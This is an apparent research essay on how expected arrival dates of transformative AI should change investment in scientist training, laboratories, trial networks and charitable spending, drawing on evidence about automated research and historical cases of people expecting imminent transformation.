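A student who starts university this autumn might become an independent scientist around 2036 and work until about 2066. If AI can do research by 2036, those ten years of training look like a poor investment. With a 4% discount rate and a 3.8% annual hazard of transformative AI, an expected 45% of the career's value comes before transformative AI arrives. That share rises to 64% with the panel's hazard of 2.1% and falls to 11% with Metaculus's 12%.

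Even these shares may be too high, because AI could automate research well before it transforms the economy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. A discovery is also worth less if AI would soon have made it anyway. If a scientist finds something in 2040 that AI would have found in 2045, the world gains only five extra years of its use. At a 4% discount rate, those five years account for 18% of the value of a permanent benefit.

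All this assumes that AI that automates research can do everything a scientist does, but research consists of very different tasks, and AI is much better at some than at others.

### Which parts of research AI covers

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks. Eight are mainly cognitive: reviewing what is known, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethical approval, analysing data, interpreting results, writing papers and publishing them. The ninth, running the experiments, is physical. The paper estimates, from a review of published results, that the AI of 2025 could roughly double the speed of research. Future systems might speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times.

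The largest speedups that Hebenstreit and colleagues found come from single demonstrations with rough comparisons. One system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, a job that human editors say takes them 10 to 40 hours. Gains in the laboratory were often smaller. For example, a robotic system made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. The eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted thought AI could greatly speed up writing and publishing, but were sceptical that it could do the same for designing and running experiments.

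Mathematics is different because a computer can both propose an answer and check it. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has few links and any two points are only a few steps apart. Between January and early October 2026, contributors replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the table's 126 entries. DeBardeleben warns that the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the burst. This month OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. People now have to check these results and work out which matter.

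*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that disciplines will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove bottlenecks in checking results. A single ℓ for "scientists" would therefore be misleading, because research automation threatens someone who proves theorems sooner than someone who runs malaria trials.

### Evidence from AI companies and an outside test

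AI companies have the most experience of automated research, because they try it on their own work. OpenAI says it now has, by its own measurements, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

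Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a similar measure from Anthropic, which says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Both companies sell the systems they are measuring.

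Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Claude agents, given a score to aim for, studied how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

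Agents do worse when they have to judge for themselves what a good answer would be. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

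The agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults the researchers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. None started again with a new approach, although each had spent less than half its model budget.

This is a small study, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor of "AI as normal technology", are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on a rerun of one question. Newer models may do better. R&D World reports Anthropic's claim that its September model, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6% on a test of scientific work by agents, compared with 22.4%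 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study is good evidence that agents lacked research judgement in mid-2026, but weak evidence about what they will lack in 2036, when today's new students would finish training.

### Why output might only double

Suppose a research project takes two years, one at a desk and one in a laboratory. If AI makes the desk work instant but the laboratory work takes as long as before, a scientist can finish a project every year instead of every two. Output doubles, and even a far more intelligent AI could not increase it further without speeding up the laboratory work.

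Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes instant and the rest doesn't change, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − p)

This is 2 when *p* is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slow steps "weak links" and argues that economic growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of them. Human code review has already become a weak link at Anthropic, where Claude writes code faster than engineers can review it.

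If AI doubles the time scientists have for experiments, output doubles only if the laboratory has room for twice as many experiments. An institute might have ten scientists who each spend half their time at a desk and half at a laboratory bench, with five benches that are always full. If AI takes over the desk work, all ten scientists are free to use a bench full-time, but there are still only five benches. Output doesn't change, and five scientists have nothing to do. An eleventh scientist would add nothing, but a sixth bench would raise output by a fifth. Before AI, the sixth bench would have stood empty because no scientist had time to use it.

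The same AI can therefore make a trained scientist redundant and a laboratory more valuable. If the institute builds five more benches, all ten scientists are useful again and produce twice as much as before. The value of training another scientist depends partly on whether anyone is paying for a place for them to work.

One objection is that AI will speed up the slow steps too. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts weaker bottlenecks than Jones does, probably because its author expects AI to be more general. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest scenario it discusses from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reaches 13%. Jones and Tonetti base their model on past automation in the United States, which may be a poor guide to machines that can do almost any task. Such forecasts also differ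 so much because raising *p* from 90% to 95% in the formula doubles output again, and nobody can yet measure *p* that precisely.

### What may stay scarce

DeBardeleben accepts that capable agents would also make it easier to choose questions and check results, since both involve reasoning. He thinks the lasting limits are things that reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority to approve a risky experiment. His employer, Los Alamos National Laboratory, has rare facilities and that kind of authority, so it would gain if people accepted his argument, but most of his examples are hard to dispute.

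Investment in physical access to research equipment and materials is more likely than most to keep its value after transformative AI. Telescopes have limited observing time, specimens need preparation, and some facilities need a safety review before each experiment. Computing power may also run short. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that it came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews.

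Long-term observation is even harder to replace. Anthropic acknowledges that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Better models might predict some of the effects, but regulators and patients would want to know whether the predictions were right. Old data also keep their value, because nobody can go back and record what was missed at the time.

Trust and oversight depend on institutions. Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to give a drug to millions of people, and answer for it if the decision is wrong. DeBardeleben argues that people can't hold today's AI agents accountable like this. A society could choose to let AI decide anyway, so whether people keep this role depends on politics as well as technology.

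Humans' advantage in judging which ideas to pursue is less secure. AI models can often improve on a researcher's bad decisions and are getting better at it, though they seldom improve on good ones. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 points where one of its researchers had chosen badly. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. By April 2026 it rated the best model's suggestion higher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

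If judgement stays scarce, automation may make it harder to teach. DeBardeleben points out that junior scientists learn judgement from routine work, such as running simulations for a senior colleague and finding out why an instrument failed. If AI agents do this work, institutions will have to arrange practice deliberately. He cites a proposal, borrowed from aviation and nuclear control, to keep people responsible for certain steps so that they don't lose the skill. A funder who accepts this reasoning should pay for supervised time with instruments and real data before paying for more training in writing code.

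### How slowly lost scientists return

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the wartime bombing of laboratories affected German science. A 10% loss of human capital reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies) in the short run, four times as much as a 10% loss of physical capital. Only the damage from the dismissals persisted in the long run.

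These results come from a time when thinking was scarce and most equipment was cheap by today's standards. If AI supplies much of the thinking, the four-to-one ratio could shrink or reverse. The persistence matters more for decisions about training. Money alone may not restore a department that loses its best scientists, because it also loses the people who would have trained and chosen the next ones.

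A gap in training would also reduce the number of scientists for decades. Suppose a government admits the same number of science students every year, each of whom trains for ten years and works for thirty. If it admits none between 2026 and 2031, the shortage of scientists doesn't begin until 2036. From 2041 to 2066, the workforce is a sixth smaller than it would have been. The government could admit extra students from 2031, but they would need supervisors and wouldn't finish training until 2041. At an annual hazard of 3.8%, there is a 57% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then.

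### Payoff times compared

Other scientific investments pay off sooner than a decade of training does. The timings in this table are illustrative. The last three columns show the share of each investment's value that comes before transformative AI arrives, at a 4% discount rate.

| Investment | Years until useful | Years of use | Hazard 2.1% | Hazard 3.8% | Hazard 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a school leaver as a scientist | 10 | 30 | 64% | 45% | 11% |
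| Doctoral place for a graduate | 5 | 30 | 71% | 55% | 19% |
| Network of clinical trial sites | 4 | 25 | 75% | 60% | 24% |
| Shared laboratory facility | 3 | 20 | 79% | 66% | 30% |
| Long-term health data collection | 2 | 40 | 72% | 57% | 25% |

The shared facility has the advantage of speed, but what happens after AI arrives matters at least as much. AI might propose a thousand promising drugs where scientists now propose fifty, so a trial network that can test ten would have a much better list to choose from. If this made each trial twice as valuable, ℓ would be −1, and the network would be worth 140% of its value without AI at a hazard of 3.8% and 176% at 12%. At the same hazards, a doctoral place with an ℓ of 0.5 would keep 77% and 60% of its value.

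Transformative AI could raise or lower the value of a shared facility. DeBardeleben expects AI-run laboratories to be most useful where people can standardise specimens, protocols and instruments. A building full of equipment designed for human hands may need an expensive refit, so a funder might pay more for a building that engineers can adapt.

Collecting data early has an unusual advantage, because a study that follows people through their lives cannot go faster than they age. A study that begins in 2026 will have twenty years of records in 2046. If transformative AI arrives in 2036, a new study started then will not have twenty years of records until 2056. The older study could still have measured the wrong things. Keeping blood samples as well as test results would reduce that risk, since scientists could later run tests on the samples that don't yet exist.

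### Local capacity in LMICs

LMICs need scientists both to make discoveries and to test whether other people's discoveries work locally. The medical AI tool that gave bad advice in Nigeria shows why such testing matters. All eight experts whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted named the scientific community's absorption of new tools as a critical bottleneck. This bottleneck is likely to be worse in a country with few scientists.

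Mousa, who wrote Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, names trial infrastructure, the capacity to approve new treatments, and data on underrepresented populations as investments with long lead times. Their value can rise as timelines get shorter. For example, if a trial network's only benefit is that AI-discovered treatments reach a country five years sooner, all of that benefit comes after AI arrives, so an earlier arrival means less discounting. If the network is ready in time, a benefit tied to the arrival date keeps on average λ/(δ + λ) of its undiscounted value. That is 34% at the panel's hazard of 2.1%, 49% at 3.8%, and 75% at Metaculus's 12%. A donor who trusts Metaculus should therefore value this benefit more than twice as much as one who trusts the panel. Shorter timelines have the opposite effect on the value of training a malaria researcher whose work AI would duplicate.

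If the network takes four years to build, there is a 38% chance that AI will arrive before it is finished, assuming a hazard of 12% a year. The network could still be ready in time for most of the new treatments if, as Amodei expects, AI takes five to ten years to discover them.

Trial sites also need staff, so in many LMICs the reasons to fund infrastructure are also reasons to fund training. Training people to run trials, review trial statistics or inspect factories seems a safer investment than training people mainly to propose new molecules. Donors also have to consider whether trainees will stay, because a regulator who moves abroad does little to get drugs approved at home, even if the training was valuable to her.

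### What students and funders are choosing

Employers' choices are easier to observe than students'. DeBardeleben cites recent payroll data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 is falling further behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The researchers who analysed the data do not claim that AI caused this. Payroll records don't show how many students decided against a doctorate because they expected AI to do the work.

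AI companies, which have the strongest reason to believe in automated research, still employ human researchers and give them expensive tools. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days. These researchers are experienced and work in a field where AI is unusually helpful, so this spending is weak evidence about whether to train a new biologist.

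Coefficient Giving says in its call that it is more interested in getting people to work on the key problems than in funding research projects specified in advance. Its grants will usually last two years. A trained scientist can move to a new question in that time, but training a new scientist takes ten years.

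## What happened when people expected imminent transformation

People have often neglected the future because they expected the world to end or to change beyond recognition. These cases give some idea of what people give up when they stop planning for the long term, and what they lose if the expected event doesn't happen. We can't use them to estimate how often such expectations come true, because we mostly remember the ones that were wrong, especially the most dramatic. A mistaken reading of the Bible also isn't evidence against a forecast based on computing power and test scores.

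### Expecting the end of the world

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, concluded from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return around 1843. He read the book's 2,300 days as years and counted them from a Persian decree of 457 BC. When Christ did not appear, another preacher, Samuel Snow, recalculated the date as 22 October 1844. Historians often put the number of believers between 50,000 and 100,000. Some left crops in the field, closed their shops or gave away their money.

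Afterwards, Millerite leaders had to organise help for families with nothing to live on that winter, but most believers probably lost no more than a season's income. In one Adventist story, a farmer even made a profit, because the potatoes he had refused to dig escaped a rot that ruined his neighbours' crop. Hostile newspapers invented or exaggerated other stories. Francis Nichol, who went through the records in the 1940s, found no good evidence that believers had waited in white robes, though as an Adventist he had reason to defend them.

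The Xhosa cattle-killing was far worse. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about fifteen in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, reported a message from the ancestors that the dead would rise, with new cattle and full grain pits, if the living killed their cattle, destroyed their grain and stopped planting. The Xhosa had lost land to the British in a series of wars. A lung disease from Europe was already killing their herds, so a cattle owner could think he was giving up less than it seemed, since the animals might soon die anyway. When the dead did not appear that August, believers blamed neighbours who had kept their cattle, and the killing went on until February 1857.

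The historian Jeff Peires estimates that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and that some 40,000 people starved. Hungry believers took cattle from people who had kept theirs, so scepticism gave only partial protection. The colony's governor, Sir George Grey, used the famine to recruit labourers and give land to settlers. Most of the written records come from colonial officials, and historians still argue about why so many people obeyed, but they agree that the famine was enormous.

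A Xhosa family that had killed its herd and destroyed its seed grain had almost nothing to start again with, while a Millerite who had left his potatoes in the ground still had a field to plant in the spring.

In the years before 1975, Jehovah's Witnesses gave up things whose loss they would feel only gradually. In 1966 their publisher, the Watch Tower Society, calculated that 6,000 years of human history would end in the autumn of 1975. It suggested, without quite promising, that Christ's thousand-year reign might begin then. Its magazine *Awake!* told young readers in 1969 that they would never grow old in the present world, and asked where that world would be by the time they finished university. In 1974 a newsletter praised members who were selling their homes to spend the remaining time preaching.

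A 16-year-old Jehovah's Witness who took the Watch Tower Society's advice in 1969 to forgo university was 22 when the expected date, 1975, passed, and had more than forty years of work ahead without a degree. The number of active Witnesses fell by about 3% between 1976 and 1978. The Society's publications are good evidence of what it advised, but nobody counted the members who sold homes or turned down university places, and some would have done so anyway.

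Economists reached the next group of believers before the predicted date. Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, had calculated from biblical dates, starting with Noah's flood, that God would take the faithful to heaven on 21 May 2011. Some of his listeners left their jobs or spent their savings on advertising his prediction. One retired New York transport worker reportedly spent $140,000.

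Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered some of Camping's followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum after 21 May. Nearly all took the $5, even when the later payment was $500. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but had set no date for it, would wait for much smaller sums.

Someone who cares only about the money and turns down $500 for $5 must think there is less than a 1% chance that the $500 will be of any use. But Augenblick and colleagues model faith as something people want to have, following Pascal's argument that belief in God requires little and may earn an infinite reward. A follower who feared that doubt would keep them out of heaven might refuse the $500 without being 99% sure of the date. The sample was small, and $500 is much less to give up than a career, but a choice about real money is still better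 evidence of belief than a survey answer. None of the AI forecasts discussed earlier puts anywhere near 99% probability on a single day.

### The Second Coming and climate policy

Many more people believe in a Second Coming without expecting it on any particular day. Barker and Bearce (2013), in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, asked whether such people care less about slow problems, and found that Americans who believe in Christian end-times theology are less likely than others to support policies against global warming. Their main figure, quoted in Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, is that belief in the Second Coming lowers by "more than 12 percent" the probability of strongly agreeing that the government should act.

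Barker and Bearce see this as an important reason for political resistance. Dolan (2013), in *Belief In Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action*, quotes their finding that 76% of Republicans in a 2006 sample said they held the belief. If the effect is 12 percentage points and the belief causes it, strong support among Republicans would be about 9 points higher without the belief. That would matter in a close vote, but it would leave most of the gap between the parties unexplained.

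It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from a short time horizon. A person can believe that Christ will return but think it may take another thousand years, and the chance of it happening in any given year is then too low to change whether a sea wall is worth building. The effect could also arise because believers distrust climate scientists or think that God would not let people ruin the planet. A survey that asked *when* people expect the end would be a better test, because if short time horizons drive the effect, those who expect the end within twenty years should care least about warming in 2100.

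### Saving less for fear of nuclear war

During the Cold War, people who had no interest in prophecy also had reason to doubt that they would reach retirement. If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year and would make savings useless, a dollar saved for thirty years loses 26% of its expected value. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that Americans had saved less when war seemed more likely. He added measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving, including the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe.

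Every test in the earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982), supported a large and statistically significant effect on private saving. Slemrod did not call the tests conclusive. The clock's hands moved only ten times between 1947 and 1981, so anything else that changed slowly over those decades could produce the same pattern.

Two later studies looked for the effect elsewhere. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared twenty OECD countries in the early 1980s, using Gallup surveys. A 10% rise in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a 4.1-percentage-point fall in the net private saving rate. An effect that large is hard to believe, and with only twenty countries, two or three unusual ones can strongly influence the result.

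Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* compares individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after controlling for many differences in circumstances and psychology. This is the most convincing of the studies, though it can't rule out that something unmeasured, such as general gloom about the future, made people both fearful and unwilling to save.

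If the effect is real, some households reached old age with less money than they would otherwise have had. They may still have been right to save less, because the risk may have been as high as they thought and they enjoyed the money when they spent it. If they made a mistake, it was in how much they cut their saving, which nobody has measured.

### The famine of 1975

In 1967 William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They argued that population was growing so much faster than harvests that mass starvation was certain within a decade, and that the United States would not have enough spare grain for everyone. India had just had two terrible harvests and relied partly on American wheat. The brothers proposed sorting countries the way army doctors sort the wounded, with food going to Pakistan and Tunisia but none to India, Egypt and Haiti,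 which they considered beyond saving.

The American government never adopted the list, so the harm to consider is what would have happened if it had. India, which the Paddocks had given up on, then had about half a billion people. Between 1967 and 1971 its wheat harvest roughly doubled, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties and used more fertiliser and irrigation. Famine did not disappear, and Bangladesh had a severe one in 1974.

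The new wheat came from a breeding programme that began in Mexico in the 1940s, more than twenty years earlier. Someone expecting catastrophe might have cancelled such a slow investment. The Paddocks knew about agricultural research but thought its results would come too late. If donors in the 1950s had thought the same and stopped funding the programme, the brothers' forecast would have been much closer to the truth.

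Warnings like theirs may also have encouraged governments to spend more on farming. If so, the forecast failed partly because people took it seriously, and counting it as an ordinary mistake would be unfair.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

Optimistic forecasts can do harm too. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, said that Americans' children would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. A year later the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. Both had some grounds for hope, since physicists had built a working reactor four years after discovering nuclear fission.

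Few people stopped doing anything as a result. American utilities kept building coal plants and households kept paying their bills. The clearest neglect was in research, because most federal money for energy research before the 1973 oil crisis went to nuclear power. This may have delayed wind and solar power, but nobody can say by how much.

The losses from investing too much in the expected future are easier to measure. In the 1970s a group of public utilities in Washington State began building five reactors because they expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly. It did not, and construction costs rose far beyond the plans. The utilities finished one reactor, and in 1983 they defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Their own demand forecasts did more of the damage than Strauss did. Nuclear power succeeded in some places, including France, where it supplied about three-quarters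 of the electricity by the late 1980s.

### When the railways did come

Sometimes the transformation arrives and old investments do lose their value. Railways made canals less valuable, but much more slowly than one might expect, and some canals had earned back their construction costs long before that.

New York State opened the Erie Canal in 1825, and within about twelve years the tolls had covered its construction debt. By 1842 railways connected the cities it served. The state protected its investment by making the railways pay canal tolls on freight until 1851, and traffic on the canal didn't peak until 1872. If the state had foreseen the railways in 1817 and therefore decided not to build the canal, it would have given up nearly half a century of growing use.

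The Chesapeake and Ohio Canal fared worse and never repaid its investors. Its builders broke ground on 4 July 1828, the same day as the opening ceremony of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, which was also heading for the Ohio River. The railway reached Cumberland, in western Maryland, in 1842. The canal got there in 1850, at a cost of more than $11 million, and went no further, though it carried coal until 1924. Its benefits had started too late. For the same reason, the early arrival of transformative AI would reduce the value of a vaccine due in twenty years more than that of a clinic that opens this year.

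The public lost less than the investors did. When a railway forced a canal to halve its tolls, the canal's owners lost income, but the merchants who used it kept the difference. The canal also gave them an alternative if the railway charged too much. A funder who cares about everyone would therefore choose a lower ℓ for such a canal than its shareholders would.

Owners can also find new uses for an old asset. The tea clipper *Cutty Sark* was launched in November 1869, less than a week after the Suez Canal opened and gave steamships a much shorter route to China. Within about eight years the ship had lost the tea trade. In the 1880s its owner used it profitably to carry wool from Australia, a long, windy route on which sailing ships could still compete.

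### Saving for retirement

A few people who work on AI have changed their own plans. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stopped paying into his pension account about a decade ago. He puts the chance of human extinction within the next ten years above 50%.

Elon Musk gives the same advice as Soares but expects the opposite outcome. In January, he said that saving won't matter because AI will create a world of abundance, according to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Musk's reason fits the redundancy version of the argument rather than Soares's loss version.

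People's reasons are not always this simple, and reporters sometimes oversimplify them. Tangermann writes in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects humanity to be gone by the time he retires. In the *Atlantic* article that Tangermann was summarising, Hendrycks expected full automation by then, if people were still around. He had given another reason in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), which was that he wanted money he could reach in a disaster. That is an argument for saving outside a pension account. Early withdrawals from American pension accounts usually incur a 10% penalty on top of income tax, but a worker who avoids these accounts may lose an employer's contributions.

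Marketplace also interviewed Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI. They were not saving for their children's college, and were spending some of the money they would have saved on an expensive holiday. The Korineks expected an economic revolution, but they responded as Slemrod expected people who feared a nuclear war to respond.

The cost of stopping contributions builds up slowly. A worker who has not contributed $6,000 a year for the last ten years would have about $75,000 less today, assuming a 5% return after inflation. At the same return, that $75,000 would have grown to about $256,000 after another 25 years, without further contributions.

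Whether this is a mistake depends on how likely the money is to be lost or unnecessary. At the same 5% a year, a dollar saved for thirty years becomes $4.32. If a dollar is worth as much to the saver then as now, saving is the better choice unless that probability is above 77%. Someone with no other savings would need an even higher probability to justify not saving, because each dollar will matter more to them if they grow old in an ordinary world. Soares may well be above the threshold, since his estimate covers only the next decade and he would presumably add some risk after that, but most of the forecasters discussed earlier are far below it.

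One participant in *Rational retirement plans*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that short timelines could justify saving somewhat less, but probably not saving nothing, because reaching retirement without money would be very unpleasant if superintelligence hadn't arrived.

Others think that short timelines are a reason to save more. A commenter in *How much money should we be saving for retirement* claims that stock markets have not priced in an early AGI, and that shares in AI and computer chip companies could rise a thousandfold. That would require the companies to survive and governments to keep respecting shareholders' property. If returns were that high, a saver would need to put away very little.

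*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* offers a less speculative reason. In its model, households compete for future AI labour, so they save substantially more than they do in standard models. But the model assumes that all households hold the same beliefs about when AI will arrive, and real households disagree about this.

There seems to be no good survey of how many people have cut their saving because of AI. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* describes a *Business Insider* poll of newsletter readers about Musk's advice. About 200 replied, and 6% said they would stop worrying and let AI take care of the future. People who answer such polls are not typical of other people, and they can give this answer without saving any less.

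### Leaving or changing a course of study

Some students have left university. Joshua Clymer, who was studying mathematics and computer science at Columbia, told Marketplace in 2023 that he saw little point in spending two more years on a diploma when AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades. Those two years ended in 2025, and AI had not replaced most jobs by then. But he had left for a job in AI safety, which he considered more urgent, so he was replacing one investment with another. Landymore, citing a report by *Forbes*, describes a student who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated.

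Such cases appear to be rare, but many students are making smaller changes to their plans. The Lumina Foundation and Gallup surveyed 3,801 American college students in October 2025, and 16% said they had already changed their major or field of study because of AI. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 47% of enrolled students had given at least a fair amount of thought to doing so.

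Some of them may be among the 16%, so we can't add the two figures. The share was about 70% among students of technology and vocational subjects, compared with 54% in business and the humanities and 52% in engineering. Men (60%) were more likely than women (38%) to have thought about it.

These students were responding to the job market, and changing subject is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up on education. Someone who moves from programming to nursing still finishes with a qualification. The survey used a panel of volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for all students. Those who changed subject may have had other reasons too. Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) also reports that a third of students had considered leaving their course in the previous six months, most often citing stress and mental health, followed closely by cost.

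## Dividing resources between early and late arrival

A health funder must set next year's budget without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose the money can go to slow work, such as training nurses, or to fast work, such as pain relief. A dollar of slow work does 3 units of good if AI comes late and none if it comes early. A dollar of fast work does 1 unit either way.

If returns are constant, so that the millionth dollar does as much good as the first, the funder should spend the whole budget on one option. Slow work's expected value is 3 times the chance of late arrival, so it is the better choice when that chance is above a third. The nurses would get the whole budget at 34% and nothing at 32%, and no forecast of AI is precise enough to justify moving all the money over a difference that small.

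Returns usually diminish, because funders pay for the best opportunities first. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on one kind of work adds the same amount of good. The next dollar is then worth half as much once spending has doubled. Let *p* be the chance of late arrival and *s* the share of the budget that goes to slow work. The next dollar is worth 3*p*/*s* in slow work and 1/(1 − *s*) in fast work, and the best division makes the two equal:

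*s* = 3*p* / (3*p* + 1)

Slow work gets 75% of the money if late arrival is certain, 64% if its chance is 60%, and 38% if its chance is 20%. So even a funder who strongly expects AI to come early should still spend a good deal on slow work. The formula never cuts either side to zero because it assumes logarithmic returns, which make the first dollar extremely valuable, but some real programmes are not worth even their first dollar.

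### Cook's model and a possible warning

In 2022 Tristan Cook posted a model on the Effective Altruism Forum that covers when to spend as well as what to spend on. Each year's spending on slow work adds to a stock of benefits, which gradually shrinks. Fast work helps only in the year the funder pays for it, and unspent money earns interest. AI's arrival ends all further benefit from slow work. The model calculates how much to spend on each kind of work each year to do the most expected good.

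In Cook's main example, the best fast interventions do five times as much good as the best slow ones in the first year but a quarter as much in the long run, the same ratios as in the introductory example of pain relief and schooling. Cook assumes that money grows by 5% a year, that the discount rate is 3%, and that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. When Cook changes those dates to 2030 and 2040, the model allocates more money to fast interventions.

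In both examples, the best slow intervention does more good per dollar than the best fast one. If its benefit fades by 5% a year, the two would be equal at a hazard (the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) of about 12%. As of 2022, a median arrival date of 2040 implies a hazard of about 4%, and a median of 2030 implies about 9%. The model still allocates money to fast work, partly because the best slow opportunities run out.

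Cook also included a 50% chance that the funder learns a year ahead that AI will arrive and spends everything left on work that takes effect quickly. This gives the funder a reason to save, but money spent in a rush may achieve little. If the good done in a year grows with the square root of spending, ten times the usual budget does only 3.2 times as much good. Charities would also need staff and supplies ready before the warning, and Cook suggested that funders might build that capacity. He described the model as sensitive to its inputs and meant for illustration, not for making decisions.

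Jackson Wagner objected that a funder who saw such changes coming should prepare for them or try to influence them. He wrote that spending everything on quick relief instead "almost seems like parody". In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines*, he later explained that he had meant giant donors, not individuals. He also suggested work between global health and AI safety, such as reforming clinical trials so that AI's discoveries reach patients sooner, or getting new medicines to people who can't afford them. Cook agreed there that dumping money at the last minute was "a bit silly", but still thought it reasonable to spend faster and save less.

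Wagner's objection works well against the last-minute spree but less well against a moderate shift towards fast work, because a patient dying in pain this year gains nothing from a better trial system in 2032.

### Why Coefficient Giving is spending sooner

The largest recent decision of this kind came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. The new sum nearly doubles what it had committed to them over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge. To spend more on health and wellbeing, it has halved its standard for grants, so a health programme now qualifies if it saves a year of healthy life for $100 instead of about $50.

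Its main reason for spending faster is that it expects much more money for this kind of work in the future, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Because returns diminish, each dollar will do less good when total spending is higher. Suppose all funders together spend $1 billion on a set of health programmes this year and will spend $4 billion in 2031. With logarithmic returns, a dollar in 2031 will do a quarter as much good as a dollar now. A dollar invested at 5% a year will have grown to $1.28 by then, so investing it and giving later will do about a third as much good as giving it today. Waiting would do more good only if the investment earned more than about 32% a year.

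Charities also need time to grow. One that will have to spend four times as much money five years from now must hire people and enter new regions before then, which takes money now.

Transformative AI is a secondary reason. It may reduce the need for aid later, which favours spending a fixed sum sooner. Coefficient Giving also mentions that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster, but does not say how much of the extra $825 million it would have given for any one of these reasons. Other funders therefore can't use the decision to work out how much AI timelines alone should change a budget.

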